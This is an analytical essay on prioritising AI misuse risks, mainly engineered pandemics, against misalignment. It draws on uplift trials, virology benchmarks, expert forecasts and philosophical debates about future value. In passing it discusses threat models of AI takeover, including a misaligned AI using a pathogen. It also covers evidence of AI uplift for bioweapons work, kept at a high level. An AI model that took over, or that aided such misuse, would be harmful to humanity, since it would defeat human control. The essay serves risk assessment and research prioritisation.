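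Her figures also apply only after civilization has collapsed, which the plague in the example might never cause. If the plague had a 3% chance of destroying industrial civilization, and the survivors then had a 3% chance of never recovering, c would be about 0.1%. Plagues also leave roads, factories and libraries standing. But the Black Death is imperfect evidence about people who want to kill as many others as possible, because they might release a second pathogen while the survivors were still dealing with the first.

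Estimates differ partly because writers mean different things by "recovery". *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, which measures catastrophes in "units of extinction", says that the word has no standard definition. It counts a civilization as recovered once it has regained enough technology that it could cause its own collapse, which means it would face the same dangers again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore examines how likely humanity is to eventually settle other stars, allowing for several collapses along the way.

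This can make a large difference to c. Suppose, for illustration, that civilization today has an 80% chance of reaching a safe and lasting future, and that a rebuilt civilization would have only a 60% chance because it had less coal or worse institutions. Even with a 97% chance of rebuilding, a collapse would cut the chance of a safe and lasting future from 80% to about 58%, a loss of more than a quarter of the future's expected value.

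In a comment on the video's script, Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter on collapse for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). He thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but possible, and he considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be worse than today's. In the online discussion *irrecoverable collapse*, one participant questioned the assumption, common since Parfit, that the last 1% of humanity would rebound. Another feared that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism or to AI systems with worse values. Someone replied that any global government needs advanced technology, so global totalitarianism would require a good deal of recovery first.

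A c below 1% seems reasonable for misuse that kills a tenth of humanity, but nobody has measured it. For misuse that kills nearly everyone, c could be many times higher, and humanity might not recover.

### How much future there is to lose

Thorstad's objections concern V. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument but questions whether the expected future is as large as Bostrom's figures suggest. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which each century of civilization has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. In this model, an action taken now affects only this century's risk.

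Let W be the expected value of the future. Civilization survives the century with a probability of 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and faces the same prospects as before, so

W = (1 − r) × (v + W)

Solving this gives W = v(1 − r)/r, which also means that v + W, the reward for surviving this century, equals v/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

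f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century like the present one, which is a great deal of value but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

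The same model is awkward for people who think the danger is high and will stay high, because a higher constant risk makes the expected future worth less. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries, compared with almost a thousand at 0.1%.

The result is less stark if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and nearly 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction most when the risk is already low.

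In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies this reasoning to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. An extra chance of that size that humanity survives the whole billion years is a change in cumulative risk, the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even that small a chance of lasting so long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many writers who make this argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. People today can influence the risk in their own century, and perhaps in a few after it, but they have little control over the rest.

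Thorstad also argues that estimates for one risk tend to leave out all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological existential catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a 20% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from any cause, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because other disasters would often destroy the future that the spending had saved. When he also assumed that the spending reduced risk only in this century, it rose to between $250 and $1,000. By comparison, leading global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

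These figures leave out the people the same spending would save in pandemics that don't cause extinction. Saving them is a benefit whether or not humanity has a long future, so doubts about V weaken the case for preventing permanent catastrophes more than the case for preventing recoverable ones.

His last objection is that people may choose to have far fewer children than calculations like Bostrom's assume. Those calculations multiply the number of people that Earth or the galaxy could support by the time available. The global fertility rate has fallen from more than 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is below the replacement level in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global rate settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

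Long-range forecasts of family size deserve some scepticism, and AI could make this one wrong. A superintelligence might greatly extend life or create digital minds with wellbeing of their own, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates. Groups with many children might also become a larger share of the population, though he notes that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups.

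The table applies these futures to the plague that kills 800 million people. The rows with a constant risk assume ten billion lives per century. The last column uses a 3% chance of never recovering, which is the pessimistic end of Rodriguez's range for a much worse disaster.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives at stake (V) | Plague compared with extinction, c = 0.1% | Plague compared with extinction, c = 3% |
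|---|---|---|---|
| Only present lives count | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Fertility stays low | 25 billion | 1/40 | 1/21 |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 40 billion | 1/57 | 1/24 |
| Constant risk of 1% per century | 990 billion | about 1/560 | 1/33 |
| Bostrom's future on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1/1,000 | 1/33 |

Permanent loss is ten to a thousand times as bad as the plague, depending on the row. The low-fertility row may understate how bad the plague would be. If the population shrinks by a tenth and people don't have larger families afterwards, every later generation could be a tenth smaller too, and the plague would again be about a tenth as bad as extinction. Thorstad cites other researchers' work suggesting that wars and famines could, for this reason, have effects within one or two orders of magnitude of extinction.

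### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a dangerous period between inventing powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity gets through this "time of perils", the risk could fall to a very low level and stay there, so surviving this century might secure an enormous future.

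Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and that S is the value of the safe future after it. Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part cannot exceed one century's value. The second part is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. The second part can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as N grows.

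For example, suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, and that an action removes a tenth of this century's risk. The action is worth 20 centuries if the danger ends with this century, 16 if it lasts for two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts for ten, and a tenth of a century if it lasts for fifty. A high value also requires the later period to be very safe. With two dangerous centuries and a risk of 1% per century after them, the action is worth 1.6 centuries rather than 16.

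*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's argument, uses the analogy of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

Thorstad finds the common reasons for expecting a safer future unconvincing. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But a few countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of them does, and at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. The risk would need to fall by much more than that. Another reason, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies have more to lose and so will spend more on safety. His model treats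 consumption as the source of danger, which makes sense for climate change. But rogue AI and engineered plagues come mainly from new technology, and more research can increase the danger even when its purpose is safety.

Neither point answers the most important reply, which is that an aligned superintelligence could itself end the time of perils, as many people who work on AI think. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) suggests that it could advise on major decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. *High risk, low reward* mentions the argument that AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but deliberately leaves that argument aside.

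If the argument is right, the dangerous period could be very short, and avoiding permanent loss during it would be extremely valuable, whether the threat was a plague that killed everyone or a misaligned superintelligence. Alignment research would have the further advantage of helping to bring about the safe period.

But for the argument to work, a technology that nobody has built would have to keep the risk well below 1% per century for a very long time, while science continued to produce new dangers. A single entity with enough power to do this could also make a tyranny permanent. Aligned superintelligence is a plausible way out of the time of perils, and probably the most plausible one, but it does not justify treating V as practically infinite.

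In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán shows how widely the answers vary. He works in years instead of centuries and combines different assumptions about how risk and value change over time. He estimates the value of removing a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If risk and value stay constant, this is worth about four hours of the present world. If there is a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 55,000 years. The assumed growth in value affects the estimates far more than adding a second dangerous period later on, which lowers them by only about a quarter. The reply therefore does not require humanity to be safe for ever after its first escape.

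### If only existing people count

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only to the extent that it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, people who never exist because of extinction lose nothing, so V drops out of the formula. A plague that kills 800 million is then about a tenth as bad as extinction, however likely the survivors are to rebuild. Extra money can therefore be better spent on preventing a large recoverable disaster if the disaster is likely enough or preventing it is cheap enough.

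Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a view of this kind to ask when people should launch a superintelligence. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without one. A successful launch would bring medicine so good that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

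(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the system safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk is still almost 19%. In 2003, when he counted future generations, he thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years.

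Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. His calculation of life expectancy also leaves out much of what existing people want. Many care about what happens to their grandchildren, or want humanity to continue after they die. Some would refuse a 19% chance of killing everyone, no matter how long they might live if things went well.

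Under the paper's argument, existing people still have good reason to fund alignment research, because they would lose their own lives in an AI catastrophe, and perhaps the chance of very long ones. Misuse also matters in the model because, as Bostrom notes, specialised AI could spread the ability to make new biological weapons before a superintelligence arrives, which would make waiting more dangerous.

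Under his assumptions, some recoverable disasters look nearly as bad as extinction. If a plague caused a collapse that delayed superintelligence by a century, almost everyone who survived the plague would die of old age before superintelligence arrived. They would live about 40 more years instead of 1,400, and it would make little difference to them that later generations rebuilt. Person-affecting views therefore favour work on recoverable disasters, especially those that could set civilization back for longer than a lifetime.

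A funder need not choose one view and ignore the rest. Several rules exist for giving each of them some influence over a budget.

### Small chances of vast value

Even someone who accepts the total view may hesitate to base the decision on the largest estimates of future lives. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have estimated that the Milky Way could support 10³⁶ future lives. If so, an action with one chance in 10²⁶ of securing that future would save ten billion lives on average, and would be better than saving everyone alive today for certain. Philosophers call this preference for tiny chances of enormous gains fanaticism, and many regard it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

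Some respond by ignoring extremely small probabilities. Others give extra weight to avoiding bad or uncertain outcomes, or doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities. Each response has drawbacks. For instance, if a thousand donors each ignored every chance below one in a billion, they could each conclude that their own gift doesn't matter, even if the gifts together would make a noticeable difference.

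The objection is weaker against work on AI than it may seem. A single grant may have only a tiny chance of preventing a takeover, but many people who work on the problem think a takeover is quite likely. Paying for a small part of a large project is different from betting on an event that will almost certainly never happen. The objection is stronger when the probability of the danger is only a guess and the case for spending depends on multiplying that guess by 10³⁶.

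The same reasoning applies to misuse. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of never recovering from the plague that kills 800 million people amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than ten times the plague's own death toll. A funder who relied on that calculation would support pandemic prevention mainly to avoid an outcome that almost certainly would not follow.

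Funders who distrust such numbers can count only the next four centuries. At ten billion lives per century, V is then 40 billion. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity never recovers from the plague, extinction still counts 57 times as much, although it kills only ten times as many people.

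## How likely and how severe each risk is

Even if extinction is 57 times as bad as a plague that kills a tenth of humanity, a funder could reasonably worry more about the plague if it were a hundred times as likely. The likelihood of misuse is easier to study, because researchers can give people existing AI systems and see what they manage to do. They can't run that experiment on a superintelligence, so estimates of the danger from misalignment depend much more on argument and opinion.

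### Tests of biological knowledge

The best-known benchmark for testing AI models on dangerous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed it, excluded openly hazardous material but chose methods that could serve both harmful and peaceful research. According to the research group Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

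In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the questions. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any earlier model or any expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored all the experts, whereas o3, a year earlier, had outscored 94% of them.

These scores show that a model can answer questions that specialists get wrong, but not whether a person with bad intentions could get the answers or use them. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 versions usually steered risky requests towards general, safer information, although their refusals were sometimes inconsistent. It thought this would probably limit how much the models helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level advice. Refusals are a weaker barrier in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical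 Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure applies only to the unaltered model.

A better test of uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this for biology tasks on a computer. Novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, and novices who also had AI answered over 17% correctly. The novices with AI often did about as well as human experts. The two groups of novices scored about the same on only one test, which asked for long written answers on virology. AI therefore gives beginners a large advantage in the computer-based part of the work, but making a pathogen also takes weeks of careful work by hand, which no written test can measure.

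### The laboratory trial

The largest public study of hands-on uplift took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

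Five people without AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four people with AI (5.2%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and more people completed the step with AI than without it for 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

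So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole sequence. Four people with AI succeeded. Even if ten had, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result is still evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could quickly turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist.

This result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, at 30% and 40%.

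The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. They seem to regard laboratory skill as one barrier among several, since a fivefold increase in success only about doubles their estimate.

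One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warns against drawing overly strong conclusions from it. The trial covered only novices, and a study of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run. It may also have underestimated what the models could do, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. AI companies released four new leading models while the trial was running.

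A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most people failed at the manual work. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a method that could work, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so. Some failures came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

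Other recent work suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier than it looks. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. AI may also take over some of the manual work. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and had to step in when equipment failed. Nobody has measured how much a novice could do with such a laboratory.

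The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. That now seems too low, since the models no longer make mistakes that held people back. Uplift for trained biologists may matter more. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners.

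### Protein design, cyberattacks and attempted misuse

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins, and 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) did so, with at least one success for every target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, though not in a direct comparison with GPT-6.2.

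This matters for misuse because a person who can describe a goal in plain language may soon be able to do design work that used to require training. But the experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift. A protein that attaches to a target is also very far from a pathogen that can infect people and spread.

Anthropic has also warned about cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI, it considered its model Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. But a few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is.

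Scores on hacking tests do not show how much a model helps a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* to measure this for less skilled attackers. In this randomised trial, half of the 157 participants could use AI for hacking tasks. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, before SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, so it does not show how much the newest models help. It also did not measure how much AI helps professional hackers.

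The severity of cyberattacks is also uncertain. An attack could cost a lot of money without killing anyone, or it could cause a long power failure that kills many people. Even then, the survivors could usually repair the damage, so a cyberattack on its own is a less plausible cause of permanent catastrophe than a biological attack.

In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on whether people are trying to misuse its models, which capability tests don't measure. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) summarised this evidence for the news site Axios. Between December and August, Anthropic found and disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous, which scientists also do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic did not think the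 cases showed that an attack was imminent, and it could not always tell what the people intended. But it concluded that state actors of concern were doing substantial research of this kind and regularly got around its access controls.

Five cases in about nine months is a minimum, because the company could count only the cases it noticed on its own models. The cases don't show how much the models helped, but they make it harder to assume that nobody capable is interested in misusing AI.

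### Whether misuse could end civilization for good

People have rarely used biology as a weapon. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. The 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest modern bioattack in the United States, killed five people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and hardly any of the graduates have used their training to try to kill people.

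David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have advanced training in biology. In Sotos's terms, the number of capable people (N) has grown for decades, but the chance that each one acts (P) seems to have stayed very small.

The main objection to relying on the historical record is that it comes from a time when AI could not give violent people the knowledge of trained biologists. Untrained violent people and peaceful biologists have both produced few attacks, but the first group could become more dangerous if AI supplied that knowledge.

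The record is also too short to rule out a fairly high risk. Nobody has deliberately started an outbreak that killed 100,000 people since the Second World War. If the annual chance of such an attack had been 0.3%, the probability of seeing none in 80 years would have been 79%. If the annual chance had been 1.5%, that probability would still have been 30%. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of about 2.6.

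Causing extinction would be much harder than killing 100,000 people. In the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues that well-known estimates of existential biological risk have little evidence behind them. To cause extinction, a disease would have to be exceptionally deadly, spread almost everywhere and reach isolated communities, even as people noticed it and tried to avoid infection. The attackers would also have to want everyone dead, including themselves and their supporters. Experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the best virologists could design such a pathogen now, but Manheim said he was not sure how far away that ability was and found the uncertainty very worrying.

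Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has led biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving, answers such doubts with the example of mirror life. The molecules in living things have a consistent handedness, like a left or right glove, and mirror bacteria would be made of the reversed versions. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss these bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

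The possibility of mirror bacteria is a good reason to doubt the claim that biology could not threaten everyone. A mirror bacterium might reach an isolated community without passing from person to person, and it could also destroy crops. It gives us less reason to expect that terrorists will soon cause extinction with AI. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade, a lot of money and major technical advances. AI might shorten that time, but a well-funded laboratory would probably succeed long before a small group of terrorists could. Existential misuse is therefore possible, but it requires more unlikely steps than a recoverable attack.

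### Estimates of both risks

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. The pandemic figure includes those engineered without AI. Both figures are his own judgement, and he said they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with a larger group of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The participants spent months making estimates and trying to change one another's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe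 from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The two groups' estimates moved little closer during the tournament.

Superforecasters and domain experts both rated AI as more likely than engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. For AI, the superforecasters' median estimates were 2.1% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the AI experts' were 12% and 3%. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' medians were 0.8% and 0.01%, and the biology experts' were 3% and 1%.

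In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology and biosecurity experts about AI and epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most did not expect this until after 2030, but SecureBio found that o3 had already done it. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies a risk of 1.5% a year from 2025. That assumes the experts were right about what a high score would mean in practice. There is now reason to doubt this, because participants in the laboratory trial had access to models with excellent test scores and still mostly failed. Even before they saw the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave estimates well below 1.5%.

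Saeri and colleagues compared misuse and misalignment over a much shorter period in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts completed three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant the million deaths or $100 billion of losses mentioned earlier, or equally serious damage to something like democracy.

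The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For misalignment, the estimates were about 17% and 9%. In both cases, precautions cut the estimated risk by a little under half. This is weak evidence about which problem is easier to solve, because the experts never said what the precautions would be and, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a higher risk leaves more room for reduction.

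AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary widely. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the higher estimate seems to come from the wording alone.

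Some individual estimates are far higher, such as the more than 90% given by MIRI's leaders. An article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, reprinted as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), mentions a researcher who gave more than a 10% chance that humanity would be wiped out by 2030. Jetelina was unsure whether such warnings were accurate, publicity or a distraction from other problems with AI. The people who make them may understand the technology unusually well, but reporters tend to quote the most alarming warnings, so a few striking numbers are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

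### Comparing the numbers

The table lists the main estimates. Where an entry has an arrow, the first figure is the starting estimate, and the second is the estimate if AI becomes as capable as a top virology team (2025 survey) or if people take precautions (Delphi study).

| Source | Period | What counts | Misuse or engineered pathogens | AI or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% | 10% |
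| Tournament, superforecasters | To 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Tournament, experts | To 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 3% | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Tournament, experts | To 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | One year | Over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% → 1.5% | – |
| Saeri and colleagues | Five years | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 21% → 12% | about 17% → 9% |

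The 21% for misuse in the last row covers five years and includes events that might kill nobody, while the experts' 3% for extinction from AI covers most of a century and includes only the death of nearly everyone. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that misuse is seven times as likely.

Differences in the time periods that estimates cover are the easiest to correct. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years and about 20% over 75 years if it stays constant. But it probably won't, because the technology is changing quickly. Superintelligence also might not exist until partway through the period, which would concentrate its risk in the later years.

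Even over the same five years, the Delphi experts' 21% is fourteen times the 1.5% implied by the survey of biology experts. Part of the gap arises because the Delphi category, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers biological attacks, hacking and autonomous weapons held by states, and counts $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe even if no one dies. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already doing that much damage every year. Their category of dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, covers both misuse and misalignment, so it can't be used as an estimate of either one alone.

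The figures are also different kinds of average. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, while the tournament and the 2025 survey report medians. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the same answers had a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Saeri and colleagues note that people who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. Neither group has a clearly better record. The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial much better than the virologists did, but they have often underestimated AI. In the tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. AI experts also underestimated this,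 though by less. A funder should probably give superforecasters more weight on how often people carry out attacks, and less on how soon AI will gain a given capability.

Comparisons within a single source are safer, because the same definitions and period apply to both risks. Over five years and at a fairly low threshold, the Delphi experts put the probability of misuse slightly higher, at 21% against about 17%. The margin of error on the 21% runs from 15% to 27.5%, so the order could easily be reversed. In every comparison, AI has the higher probability of causing extinction or existential catastrophe. Ord and the tournament's experts thought it was three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to do so, and the superforecasters 38 times as likely.

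The tournament's forecasts also allow a rough estimate of how often each kind of catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and about 1% for engineered pathogens. The experts' medians give 25% for AI and 33% for pathogens, so their ratio is higher for pathogens. Dividing one median by another is imprecise, and different experts answered the questions about each risk. By both groups' figures, an engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity would usually leave survivors, but the groups differ on how often it would not. That difference greatly affects how much misuse should count for someone who cares mainly about permanent loss.

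## Where extra effort achieves more

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025), an AI researcher then at Coefficient Giving, put existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. She still advised some generalists in AI safety (people good at operations, analysis, writing and finishing projects) to move to biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that would greatly reduce the danger, while such work was harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

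The advice was for engineers and physicists, who might be more useful designing protective equipment than working on AI policy, and for people who found it hard to tell whether their work in AI mattered, or even whether it did more good than harm. Cotra did not suggest that people suited to machine learning research should leave the field.

Neglectedness alone would not justify moving money from AI safety to biosecurity. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, the risk from AI is 12.5 times as large as the risk from biology, while Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity in 2025. If doubling the spending removed the same share of either risk, an extra dollar would do about 2.3 times as much good on AI. It would do more good on biosecurity only if doubling the spending there removed more than 2.3 times as large a share. That threshold depends heavily on the risk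 estimates. With Ord's figures, AI is three times as dangerous as biology, so biosecurity would be the better use of the dollar even if it were somewhat less tractable. With the tournament superforecasters' figures for extinction, biosecurity would have to be seven times as tractable.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, questioned the comparison in a reply, asking whether the 1 to 3% included AI-enabled biological disasters and allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra said she had largely taken the figure from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who expected superintelligence about as soon as she did. She guessed it covered people using AI to make worse weapons, but not a misaligned AI using a pathogen to take over. Defences against pathogens would help in that case too, so she thought her figures understated the value of biosecurity, though not by much,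 because a takeover could happen in other ways.

Lifland also objected that AI matters for reasons other than extinction. If AI will determine most of what happens in the future, people who work on it could make a good future better, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Cotra agreed that this was a much stronger reason to stay in AI, for those who cared about it and had the right skills. But she said that most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and could fairly compare that work with biosecurity. Her answer is a good one for someone choosing a job, but weaker for a large funder, who can pay for the kinds of AI work Lifland had in mind.

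David Thorstad doubted the 2% estimate of biological risk. If the true risk were 0.1%, biosecurity would have to be about 46 times as tractable as AI safety for the next dollar to be better spent there.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Snyder-Beattie thinks biosecurity is tractable because pathogens can vary in countless ways but have only a few routes into the body. *The Four Pillars*, his outline of a defence plan, begins with the weakness of the usual approach, in which scientists list dangerous microbes and prepare a vaccine or drug for each. This works well enough against natural diseases, but an attacker can choose a microbe that isn't on the list or alter one that is. Most such lists would probably have left out mirror bacteria, for example. By contrast, a barrier that keeps particles out of the body works whatever they contain.

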